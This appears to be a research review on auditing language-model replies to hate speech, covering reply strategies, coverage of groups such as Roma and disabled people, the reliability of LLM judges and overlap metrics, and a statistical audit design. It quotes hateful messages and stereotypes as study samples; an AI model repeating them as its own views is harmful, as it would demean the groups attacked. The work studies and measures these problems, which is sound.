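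A model trained on MultiTarget-CONAN wouldn't have learned the more convincing strategies either. GPT-4 labeled 48.3% of the dataset's replies as denouncing the message, but only 12.6% as giving counterexamples and 16.9% as explaining outside causes.

### Four lines of attack

In the Stormfront experiment, Bonaldi and colleagues also tested which part of a message a reply should attack by having the model answer the whole message, its weakest point, its hateful parts or its implied statement. Annotators defined the weakest point as the one they could think of the most arguments against. The table shows the volunteers' average ratings out of 5 and the repetition rate.

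| Line of attack | Relevance | Informativeness | Cogency | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 3.50 | 2.05 | 3.18 | 7.0 |
| Weakest point | 3.64 | 1.95 | 3.13 | 5.9 |
| Hateful parts | 3.98 | 2.20 | 3.17 | 6.2 |
| Implied statement | 3.87 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 8.5 |

Replies to the implied statement scored highest for cogency and informativeness, but they were also the most repetitive. This is probably because many different posts reduce to the same implied statement, such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites". Each volunteer rated only 17 replies from a mixture of set-ups, so the repetition was hard to notice, but an operator answering dozens of posts a week would see it.

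It is uncertain whether replies to the implied statement are more cogent. The only significant difference between lines of attack was that replies to the hateful parts were more relevant than replies to the whole message. Without the safety prompt, replies to the whole message were slightly more cogent than replies to the implied statement (3.53 against 3.48).

### Describing the scope of a stereotype

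An implied statement doesn't specify how broadly the stereotype is meant to apply. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* adds a label for this with three values. A universal stereotype allows no exceptions, a majority stereotype is about most members of the group, and an essentialist stereotype treats the trait as inborn or fixed. The distinction matters because one counterexample disproves a claim about all Muslims but not a claim about most of them. The other labels record the kind of trait and whether the stereotype is explicit or implicit.

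The researchers gave small open models four versions of the prompt. Three native speakers per language then rated one model's replies to 25 messages and voted for the best reply to each.

| Information in the prompt | Cogency, English | Cogency, Spanish | Cogency, Italian | Votes in all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 3.24 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 11 |
| Message and implied statement | 2.79 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 10 |
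| Message and labels | 4.36 | 4.44 | 3.93 | 71 |
| Message, implied statement and labels | 4.57 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 133 |

The labels made a large difference, while the implied statement alone made replies less cogent in English and Italian. This seems to conflict with the Stormfront results, but in that experiment Bonaldi and colleagues told the model to focus only on the implied statement, whereas in this one the prompt merely included it.

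Length may explain part of the improvement. In the two published English examples, replies written with all the information have more than 200 words, while replies to the message alone have fewer than 90. Scores for cogency and factuality rise with the number of arguments and facts, so longer replies have an advantage. People also supplied the labels, which a working tool would have to predict. Even the English annotators agreed only moderately about whether a message contained a stereotype (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

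The researchers also compared explicit and implicit stereotypes, this time using language models as judges. When the input was the message alone, replies to implicit stereotypes scored lower in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and language. The gap averaged only 0.11 points on a five-point scale and was widest for factuality, at about 0.2. Adding the implied statement and all the labels raised scores for both kinds of stereotype by more than half a point, but the gap remained about 0.10.

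Some evidence suggests that implied stereotypes get slightly weaker replies. The comparison with stated stereotypes doesn't cover coded hate well, because a message can be openly hateful and still leave its stereotype unstated. For example, one message expresses the hope that all LGBT people die of AIDS. The stereotype that they all carry the disease is implied, but the attack is explicit.

The judges may also have missed some failures. One message complains that women object to discrimination at work even though the law now allows them to work. The dataset lists its implied statement as "women shouldn't work", which is a doubtful reading. Given only the message, the model replied that legal rights haven't ended unequal pay and harassment. Given the statement and labels as well, it argued at length that women should have jobs, which the message hadn't disputed. The judges gave the first reply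 4.44 and the second 4.94. They also gave a factuality score of 4.33 to a reply that wrongly presented the overwhelming majority of abortions as medically necessary.

### Choosing a reply by category

*Counter with Evidence!* bases its system, FIRE, on its five categories. FIRE runs two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, one after the other. The first uses similar messages from FactualCS to identify the category and the target group. If the category is misinformation, conspiracy or stereotype, FIRE searches the web for evidence. The second copy then writes a reply in the style that suits the category.

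Thirty raters preferred FIRE's replies to those of a larger fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. An automatic check of whether evidence supported the replies gave FIRE 0.97 and the best rival 0.81, but it favoured FIRE because most rivals did not have the evidence that the check used. FIRE's score fell to 0.62 when the researchers removed the step that identifies the category.

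The sample of replies covered all five categories, but the researchers don't report ratings by category, so the results can't show whether dehumanising messages get worse replies than false claims. FIRE identified the category correctly for only 70% of the test messages. When the most similar messages in its memory pointed to different categories, accuracy fell to 48%. Ambiguous hints may often be among these harder messages, although the researchers didn't test this.

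Even a correct category can lead to a poor reply. If a post calls refugees parasites and adds a false crime figure, the rule for overlaps classifies it as dehumanising, so FIRE doesn't look for evidence against the figure. Threats have no category of their own. In one of the paper's examples, a man's warning of war if women don't submit is labelled non-factual hate. The reply follows the recommended strategy of empathy, but it empathises with the man making the threat, beginning "I understand your frustration" and asking for mutual respect.

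Models trained on FactualCS can pick up such habits. Its annotators wrote the replies to the first 500 messages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the rest, about 90% of the total. The annotators checked only a sample of Gemini's replies.

### Disabled people, caste, Roma and combined identities

Several pieces of indirect evidence suggest that hate against disabled people gets weaker replies. Most moderation services were poor at detecting it, and the models that wrote out implied statements identified disabled people less reliably than most groups. FactualCS has only one piece of misinformation about them, so training on it would expose a model to many insults but hardly any false claims about topics such as benefit fraud. The model might also fail to recognise pity as hostile, such as a remark that someone would rather die than live in a wheelchair.

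None of the experiments on strategies, lines of attack, scope or hate categories gives separate results for caste or Roma. Caste-based and anti-Roma hostility can be hard for outsiders to recognise. In India, for example, a sneer about "quota doctors" can be an attack on castes that have reserved places at medical schools. A model that misses this might defend doctors or explain admission rules. FactualCS acknowledges that coded and culturally specific hate may be under-represented in its data, partly because its six annotators didn't necessarily share the background of the groups attacked.

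Message counts tend to obscure attacks that target two identities at once. The FactualCS guidelines required annotators to record every group that a message attacks, such as Muslims and women. But the published counts for the 14 groups add up to exactly 4,784, so each message appears under only one group. Mun and colleagues counted such posts under every group mentioned. Neither method shows how well models answer attacks on two identities. The closest evidence is Khorramrouz and Levy's finding about refusals and combined identities, but it comes from requests to write hate, so it doesn't show whether a model asked to defend a Roma woman would answer both the racism and the sexism.

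## Whether automatic scores can reveal differences between groups

It takes many ratings to find out whether a model answers hate against Roma or disabled people less well than hate against other groups, so researchers often have a program rate the replies. Average scores by group are only comparable if the program makes the same errors about every group, and nobody has shown this for counter-narratives. Word-overlap scores depend on which reference replies are available for each group. Language models used as judges often disagree with experts about individual replies, though some rank whole systems well.

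### How a score can hide or invent a gap

In an invented example, 80% of a model's replies about Muslims are good enough to post, but only 60% of its replies about Roma. An LLM judge accepts 90% of the good replies about either group. It also accepts 10% of the bad replies about Muslims and 50% of the bad ones about Roma, because it can't recognise invented facts about Roma. Its acceptance rates are:

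- Muslims: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- Roma: 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 74%

The 20-point gap has disappeared. If one reply in 20 is about Roma, the judge is still correct on 89% of all replies, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The judge's errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose 70% of the replies about each of two groups are good, and the judge accepts 10% of the bad ones. If it rejects 10% of the good replies about the first group and 30% of those about the second, it accepts 66% of all replies about the first group and 52% of those about the second.

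Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula:

Measured gap − true gap = b₁ − b₂, where b = α × (1 − p) − β × p

An automatic judge accepts a share α of bad replies and rejects a share β of good ones. Even when α and β are the same for every group, these errors multiply the true gap between two groups' shares of good replies by 1 − α − β. If both rates are 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points is measured as 16.

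Crayton compared an automatic scorer's performance across prompts rather than target groups. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and the scorer flagged answers for unsupported claims. It reached 0.916 overall on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, but with only 48 answers per prompt, the spread could be due to chance.

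A comparison of 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. One prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer. The rise was 2.3 points according to the language model that Crayton used as a reference, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In two other comparisons, the difference had the same direction with the scorer's labels and the reference labels. The reference labels came from a model, so they may contain errors too.

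### Scores that reward likeness to the dataset

Word-overlap metrics can give good replies low scores, because two good answers to the same message may share almost no words. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) quotes two CONAN replies to a claim that Muslims have nothing to add to "our culture". One lists the money, expertise and food that Muslims contribute. The other is from someone who owes their surgery and their journey home to a Muslim. A model that wrote either reply would score badly if the other were the reference.

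BERTScore is meant to reduce this problem by using a language model to compare the meanings of words. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared BERTScore and other measures with ratings by five people who had researched hate speech. The table shows rank correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores order the replies, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

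| Automatic score | Relevance | Coherence | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 as judge, plain prompt | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 as judge, instructions tuned on expert ratings | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

BLEU-4 was worse than useless here, since replies with more overlap tended to get lower ratings from the experts.

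Overlap scores are also higher for replies that match the dataset's style. In the contest described in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, fine-tuned systems averaged 32 words per reply, about the same as the references, and scored higher for overlap than the other systems, which averaged 58. JudgeLM ranked the longer replies higher, and the team it ranked first in English came ninth of 11 by BERTScore. Across the 11 teams, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero.

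The main problem with comparing scores between groups is that the references differ from group to group. In MultiTarget-CONAN, for example, the references about Muslims are repetitive and therefore easier to match. The number of references also matters. CONAN, which covers only Muslims, has 12.7 replies per hateful message, compared with 1.35 in MultiTarget-CONAN. If a researcher combined the two datasets and scored each generated reply against its closest reference, replies about Muslims would have far more chances of a match.

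BERTScore can also favour stereotypes directly. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) gives an example in which every metric built on a pretrained model scored a sentence with a gender stereotype above the alternative, even though the reference contained no stereotype.

### How many valid replies a dataset leaves unmarked

Some systems choose a reply from a collection instead of writing one. Researchers usually count a choice as correct only if the dataset pairs that reply with the message. In *FC-CONAN*, Junqueras, Boudin and colleagues (2026) tested how many good choices this rule misses.

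Researchers took 45 hateful messages from CONAN, which had paired them with 375 replies. They replaced those replies with similar ones from elsewhere in the dataset, kept 129, and had nine volunteers judge all 5,805 combinations of message and reply. After the researchers removed doubtful cases, 5,032 pairs remained, of which the volunteers had judged 889 appropriate. That is about 20 valid replies per message that were not marked as valid in CONAN.

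The true number is probably lower. Four reviewers checked about 4,000 of the pairs and, judging by the published counts, rejected 271 of the 702 "appropriate" labels but only 146 of the 3,295 "not appropriate" ones. Even so, the 431 confirmed pairs outnumber the 375 replies that CONAN originally paired with these messages.

The effect on scores is large. In a pilot study, two of a system's ten suggestions were correct by CONAN's labels, but people who read them accepted eight. All 12 systems that Junqueras and colleagues tested on the new combinations would have scored zero by CONAN's labels.

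A score based on incomplete labels is a lower bound, and lower bounds for two groups aren't comparable unless the labels are equally incomplete for both. Suppose a system makes eight valid suggestions out of ten for each group. If the dataset marks half of the valid replies about one group and a quarter of those about the other, the system scores four for the first and two for the second. All the FC-CONAN messages attack Muslims, so the study can't show whether labels in real datasets are more complete for some groups than for others.

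### How well language models agree with experts

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference reply. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024) reported strong alignment between such judges' scores and human ratings. In November 2026, Alali and colleagues published a larger test with less encouraging results.

They gave 12 open-weight models 1,400 human-written replies from the CSEval collection and compared the models' scores with the experts'. Each model rated relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness under three kinds of prompt. The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce:

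κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For ratings on a scale, they used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa and rank correlation can differ a lot. If an expert scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the weighted kappa is 0.

The highest weighted kappa was 0.19, for Qwen 2.5 72B's ratings of coherence. With a different prompt, the same model's rank correlation for coherence reached 0.42. No model did better than chance at rating suitableness, the quality closest to whether an NGO could post the reply. When models chose the better of two replies to the same message, the highest kappa was 0.25.

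The judges agreed with one another much more than with the experts. When comparing pairs of replies for coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, yet *Deconstructing Stereotypes* relies on it to check its three judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a panel's accuracy depends heavily on how much its members' errors overlap, so adding judges also helps less than one might expect.

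The test itself may explain some of the disagreement between the models and the experts. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence and gave half of them the lowest score for suitableness, which is surprisingly harsh for replies that researchers use as references. Because the experts' scores varied so little, a judge that used the whole scale could hardly agree with them. The models also had to output a score without writing out any reasoning, and four of them gave every reply a 1 in almost every set-up.

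The results may not apply to the models that researchers would choose as judges today. Alali and colleagues excluded closed models because other researchers couldn't reliably repeat the tests, and the open models they used are one to three generations old. In the CSEval study, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the same experts, but it scored machine-written replies, whose quality varied more. Alali and colleagues tested only human-written replies, while an audit would mostly need to score machine-written ones.

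### Agreement by target group

Alali and colleagues also broke down the results for one judge, OLMo 2 32B, by target group. The table shows its rank correlations with the experts.

| Target group | Replies | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 463 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Women | 226 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Black people | 177 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
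| LGBTQ+ people | 152 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Immigrants | 135 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Jews | 118 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Nine other groups | 129 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Agreement varied between groups, but no group had consistently higher or lower agreement across all the qualities and ways of judging. Alali and colleagues warn against reading the differences as systematic bias. For coherence, a test comparing only the rows for Black people and immigrants gives a p-value of about 0.01. But these are the highest and lowest of seven rows, and the difference isn't significant after correcting for the 21 possible pairs.

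The last row combines nine of the 15 groups, including disabled people, because each had fewer than 25 replies. The test therefore gives no separate result for several of the groups that datasets cover least.

Even equal correlations wouldn't show that the judge treats groups equally. A judge could rank the replies about each group correctly and still score every reply about one group half a point too high. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the judge's average score with the experts' average for each group, a comparison that Alali and colleagues don't report.

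Another result suggests that comparisons between groups are especially hard for these judges. The highest kappa for coherence was 0.25 when both replies answered the same message, but only 0.06 when they answered different messages about the same group. Comparing groups normally means comparing replies to different messages, and those messages also attack different people.

### Why weak judges can rank systems well

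Zubiaga and colleagues obtained much better results by asking which systems write the best replies overall. They compared nine sources of replies: four models, each used with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning, plus the human-written references. Every source competed against every other on each of 20 messages, 720 comparisons in all, and the winner of each comparison got a point. Three people and JudgeLM judged the same comparisons. The published rank correlation between the resulting rankings is 0.88, compared with at most 0.50 for the overlap scores and BERTScore.

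That figure is probably too high. The published JudgeLM ranking puts the human references third, but their points would put them sixth. Ranking by points gives a correlation of 0.70, or 0.86 for the eight machine systems alone. JudgeLM therefore ranked the machine systems much as people did, but ranked the human replies lower. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that it gives higher scores to longer, more detailed replies and can't verify their facts.

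A judge can rank systems correctly even if it agrees poorly with people on individual replies, because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 70% of messages, and a judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The judge then chooses A in 56% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35). Its kappa is only about 0.26, but after 1,000 comparisons it would almost certainly rank A above B.

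In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found this pattern with recent closed models, though not all of them. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine chat systems in 4,000 general conversations that users had already voted on.

| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Pairs of systems in the same order as users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
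| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

Users' votes are an imperfect measure of quality, so a more capable judge may agree with them less. But the rankings depend on the judge. For example, GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, and more comparisons wouldn't remove such a preference.

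Research on counter-narratives also shows that a classifier's accuracy on single replies is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. Zheng and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise empathetic replies and another to recognise replies that point out hypocrisy. The empathy classifier was more accurate (0.81 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect), but only the hypocrisy classifier reliably ranked models as experts did.

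Hengle and colleagues offer further evidence for ranking by LLM judges, but it is weaker than it looks. Their judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1 on NDCG, a measure that is higher when the best items are nearer the top. On one common version of this measure, randomly ordering five replies graded from 1 to 5 would score about 0.86 on average.

### Why a good ranking doesn't justify comparing groups

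A ranking of systems compares their replies to the same messages. If a judge scores replies about Roma too high, all the systems' scores rise, and the error largely cancels out. In a comparison between groups, it does not. For example, if a judge added 0.6 points to every reply about Roma, that error would remain when those replies were compared with replies about other groups.

| | True quality, Jews | True quality, Roma | Judge's score, Jews | Judge's score, Roma |
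|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| System B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The judge correctly scores A half a point above B for both groups. But it also scores both systems' replies about Roma higher than their replies about the other group, when they are actually worse. Scoring more replies would only make this wrong result look more certain.

The 2025 paper *LLMs Judging LLMs* shows that a judge's two-level scores can identify the right ranking of systems if the judge behaves the same way towards every system. With three or more levels, this consistency isn't enough. A comparison between groups would need the judge to behave the same way towards every group, and even that might not be enough, because most ratings of counter-narratives have three or five levels.

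Language models used as judges may not reliably reveal differences between groups, because their scores can be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that most judges were severely affected by a wide range of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the order and length of answers still influenced stronger judges, though less than weaker ones.

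An automatic judge's bias towards a certain style can also create score differences between groups. JudgeLM gave high scores to a Llama 2 model that people ranked much lower, and that often opened by apologising and refusing to promote hate speech. If a model refused more often when asked to defend transgender people, JudgeLM might raise that group's average score. JudgeLM also can't check facts, so it could hide a difference in quality by scoring invented statistics about a little-known group as highly as real ones about a familiar group. Counterfactual pairs wouldn't solve these problems, since the messages given to the judge would still name the group.

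## How to audit replies by group and type of hate

To compare groups fairly, an audit needs human raters and enough messages about each group to tell a real difference from chance. The evaluations of counter-narratives described so far meet only some of these requirements. Ngueajio and colleagues, for example, changed the prompt while keeping the messages the same, but didn't break down their results by target group. Audits of other kinds of text supply many of the missing methods.

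A full audit could have seven steps:

1. List the target groups and types of hate speech before looking at any dataset.
2. Collect real messages for every combination of group and type.
3. Add counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the group named.
4. Generate several replies to each message, using the prompts and settings that people actually use.
5. Record every refusal as a result.
6. Have members of the target groups rate the replies without knowing which model or prompt produced them.
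7. Report every combination as well as the average.

### Choosing groups and messages

Anti-discrimination laws, NGOs' case records and people who receive abuse in the tool's languages are better sources for the list of groups than the MultiTarget-CONAN dataset. An auditor who uses that dataset's list won't find out how a model defends Roma or people with schizophrenia. The types of hate could be open insults, threats, false factual claims, implied stereotypes and coded language. Twelve groups and five types make a table of 60 cells, one for each combination. Attacks on two identities at once, such as those on Roma women, need their own rows.

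NGO operators can supply real messages from their daily work. Auditors shouldn't rely on a classifier to find messages, because it would miss much of the implied hate. Using new messages also reduces the risk that the test messages and their reference replies were in the model's pretraining data. If auditors can't find enough messages for a combination of group and type of hate, they should keep its cell in the results table and mark it as empty.

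Messages about every group should come from similar sources, because the source affects the replies. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 72 words for messages from MultiTarget-CONAN and 60 for the more explicit tweets that Ngueajio and colleagues tested. Command R7B's replies were shorter for MultiTarget-CONAN, at 65 words, than for the tweets, at 74. If all the messages about women were tweets and all those about Muslims came from MultiTarget-CONAN, a difference in reply length between the two groups could be due entirely to the source.

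### What counterfactual pairs can isolate

Auditors can compare replies to pairs of hateful messages that differ only in the group named, such as "Roma are lazy and live off the rest of us" and the same sentence about Muslims. If replies to the two versions consistently differ, the group's name must be the cause.

Many hateful messages stop making sense when the target group is swapped. "Learn our language or leave" makes sense as an attack on migrants but not on women. To avoid this problem, Khorramrouz and Levy started with the shorter prompts in their source collection, because longer ones contained more details about particular groups, and then picked by hand those that could apply to any group. This makes groups easier to compare but limits the comparison to generic abuse. It leaves out accusations with a particular history, such as the myth that Roma steal children, which may be the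 ones a model has the least information about.

The same words can also be more hostile towards one group than another. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) examined how often models refuse to write jokes depending on who tells the joke and whom it is about. Refusal rates changed when the two identities were swapped, for example with Black and white people. Models refused most often when an able-bodied speaker joked about disabled people, and rarely refused jokes about the speaker's own group. Both messages in a pair should therefore give the same information about the speaker, or none.

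Even when swapping one group for another makes sense, the same reply may not suit both. "Most of them live on benefits" could be about migrants or disabled people. A good reply about migrants might correct the claim. Many disabled people do receive benefits, so a good reply about them might explain that the payments cover the extra costs of a disability. A model that disputed the claim both times would treat the groups identically but give a worse reply about disabled people.

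*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) deals with a similar problem in ordinary chatbot questions. Its LLM judge gives a high bias score only if the difference between two answers is irrelevant to the question. Human raters of counter-narratives could follow the same rule by rating each reply against the message it answers, then noting whether any difference within the pair is justified. The rule also excludes refusals, so a counter-narrative audit would need to count those separately.

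An audit can use pairs of messages that differ only in the group named to test whether the name changes the reply, and real messages to see what replies users get. If a gap between groups appears only with real messages, the kind of hate each group faces is a more likely cause than the group's name.

### Testing more than one prompt

The choice of prompt can determine whether a model passes an audit. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women at work. They used four kinds of prompts and counted how often the texts contained stereotyped keywords. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups.

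| Kind of text | Highest rate among the four groups |
|---|---|
| Story continuation | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Personnel memo | 4% |

If an auditor flagged any rate above 5%, the model would pass on memos and fail on the other three kinds of text. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined all four kinds, the groups looked nearly the same.

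The difference between stories and memos is convincing, but the one between job applicants and memos isn't. Each rate comes from 200 texts, so 6.5% and 4% represent only 13 and 8 texts. Choosing the worst of several groups also exaggerates the problem. Even if the true rate were 4% for all four groups, at least one would exceed 5% in about half of such audits.

In a study of targeted messages about energy, Islam used prompts with two levels of detail. The minimal prompts gave only the reader's gender and age and whether to promote fossil fuels or clean energy. The detailed prompts added a theme, such as patriotism, and a US region. Three models wrote 48 messages from minimal prompts and 1,320 from detailed ones.

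Islam scored the messages for persuasive style by adding three parts:

- agency, from the balance of verbs that suggest control and verbs that don't
- certainty, from the balance of words like "must" and words like "might"
- commands, from the number of imperative verbs.

The gender gap is the average score for messages to men minus the average score for messages to women. With detailed prompts, GPT-4o's messages scored 0.56 for men and 0.33 for women (p = 0.002). The gap was smaller for Llama 3.3 (0.12 against −0.01, p = 0.03), and Mistral Large showed no clear difference (0.23 against 0.17, p = 0.41).

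Islam concludes that the added context amplified the disparities, but the comparison between prompts covers only word choice because 16 minimal messages per model were too few to test style or persuasion. The first version of the paper also reported higher persuasion scores for younger readers, but the abstract of the published version says that age differences vary across models.

An audit of counter-narratives could borrow the two levels of prompt but use the same number of messages for each. The minimal prompt would only ask for a reply. The detailed prompt should be the one the real tool sends, including its guidelines, examples and retrieved facts.

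### Several replies to each message

A model can answer the same message well once and badly the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

More replies per message reduce this noise only up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

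Replies to the same message also tend to resemble one another, so they don't count as separate observations. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of such replies, then:

Effective sample size = (messages × replies per message) / (1 + (replies per message − 1) × ρ)

With 22 messages, ten replies to each and a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same message, the 220 replies give about as much information as 40 independent ones. Paraphrases of a message also add less information than independent messages would. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

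Lowering the temperature makes replies more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested. An audit should use the same temperature as the tool it tests.

### Counting refusals

Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring, which hides any difference in how often a model refuses requests about different groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues measured this difference in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026). They asked three small models about situations such as working with or renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set, about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

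When Kashif and colleagues scored refusals like other answers, the group that the model refused more often looked better treated. Without refusals, one LLM judge flagged bias 2.38 times as often in answers about North Koreans as in answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, because the judge flagged little bias in polite refusals. One word list seemed to detect the refusals, but only because it contained "can", which the software had split off from "can't".

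Automatic detection of refusals also needs checking. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they used a curly one. All 20 were about North Koreans. Without them, the ratio of refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

For *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reviewers checked a keyword-based refusal detector on equal numbers of predicted refusals and predicted answers from each model and topic, because a simple random sample would have contained too few refusals. An audit of counter-narratives should also sample evenly across target groups, because the detector may miss more refusals about some groups than others.

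An audit needs more categories than refusals and answers. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate one for answers that begin with a disclaimer. In their first set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began by reminding the reader that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Auditors of counter-narratives could also add categories for clarifying questions and for replies that do a different task, such as answering in the victim's voice.

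### Rating the replies

Raters can judge replies without knowing the model, the prompt or whether a person wrote them, but the hateful message usually reveals the target group. Each rater should see the replies in a random order, with some human-written ones among them.

Raters should assess each reply's suitableness, specificity and cogency, and record whether it identified the right group and accusation. Someone also has to check the reply's facts. The audit plan should define a good reply in advance, for example as one that an operator could post without editing.

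Raters recruited from different target groups may differ in strictness. If Roma rate only the replies about Roma and Jews rate only the replies about Jews, this difference can produce a gap in scores even when the replies are equally good. To detect this, both panels should also rate a shared set of replies about several groups. Suppose replies about Roma score 0.5 points lower than replies about Jews, but the Roma panel also scores the shared set 0.3 points lower than the Jewish panel does. Strictness may then explain 0.3 points of the gap. Subtracting those 0.3 points assumes that a panel is as strict about its own group as about others, so auditors should also publish the uncorrected scores.

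*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that a language model playing a member of the attacked group identified hate speech more accurately than one playing an outsider. Because these annotators were simulated, the result only weakly supports recruiting real members of the group, and it doesn't justify replacing them with models. LLM judges could help rate large numbers of replies, but only after auditors check their ratings against human ratings for each group.

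Auditors can also test the audit itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which shouldn't differ. It adapts a method by Kaplan (2026) that also used cases with a known difference. Auditors of counter-narratives could split the replies about Muslims into two random halves, which should get similar scores. To create a known difference, they could replace a fifth of the replies about one group with platitudes. If 70% of the original replies were good and raters reject all the platitudes, the share of good replies should fall to about 56%.

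### Calculating the gaps

The audit needs one formula for refusals and one for quality:

Refusal gap = R(g) − R(r)

Quality gap = Q(g) − Q(r)

R is the share of requests that the model refuses, and Q is the share of its replies, excluding refusals, that raters judge good. The letter g stands for the group of interest and r for a reference group, which auditors should choose before seeing the results.

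The audit should also report (1 − R) × Q, the share of all requests that end in a good reply, because the quality gap can mislead without the refusal gap. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests about Jews, and 70 of the replies are good. It refuses 20 of 100 requests about transgender people, and 60 of its 80 replies are good. Q is higher for transgender people (75% against 70%), but only 60% of all requests about them end in a good reply, compared with 70% for Jews.

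For two shares p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ independent messages, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the example, the gap of 10 percentage points has an interval from about −3 to 23, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For average ratings on a five-point scale, the variance of each group's ratings replaces p(1 − p).

A gap between groups can also come from the types of hate each one faces. Suppose a model gives good replies to 80% of false claims, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, but to 60% of dehumanising and non-factual messages, whatever the group. With the mix of categories in the FactualCS dataset, 74% of the model's replies about migrants would be good, compared with 67% of those about disabled people.

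Al Hasan and Biswas faced a similar problem, because some groups appeared more often than others in toxic prompts, which models refuse more. They recalculated each group's refusal rate as though every group had the same share of toxic prompts. This changed the rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. The same method works for types of hate speech:

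Adjusted share(g) = Σ w(t) × p(g, t)

Here p(g, t) is the share of good replies to messages of type t about group g, and w(t) is the weight of that type, which is the same for every group. In the example, the adjustment removes the whole gap between migrants and disabled people. Auditors should also report the unadjusted gap, since it reflects the replies each group actually gets. They can't adjust for a type if one group has no messages of that type.

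### How many messages an audit needs

A test set of 500 pairs drawn from MultiTarget-CONAN in proportion to its groups would contain about 22 messages about disabled people and 133 about Muslims. If half of the replies about each group were good, the 95% interval for the share of good replies would run from 29% to 71% for disabled people and from 41.5% to 58.5% for Muslims.

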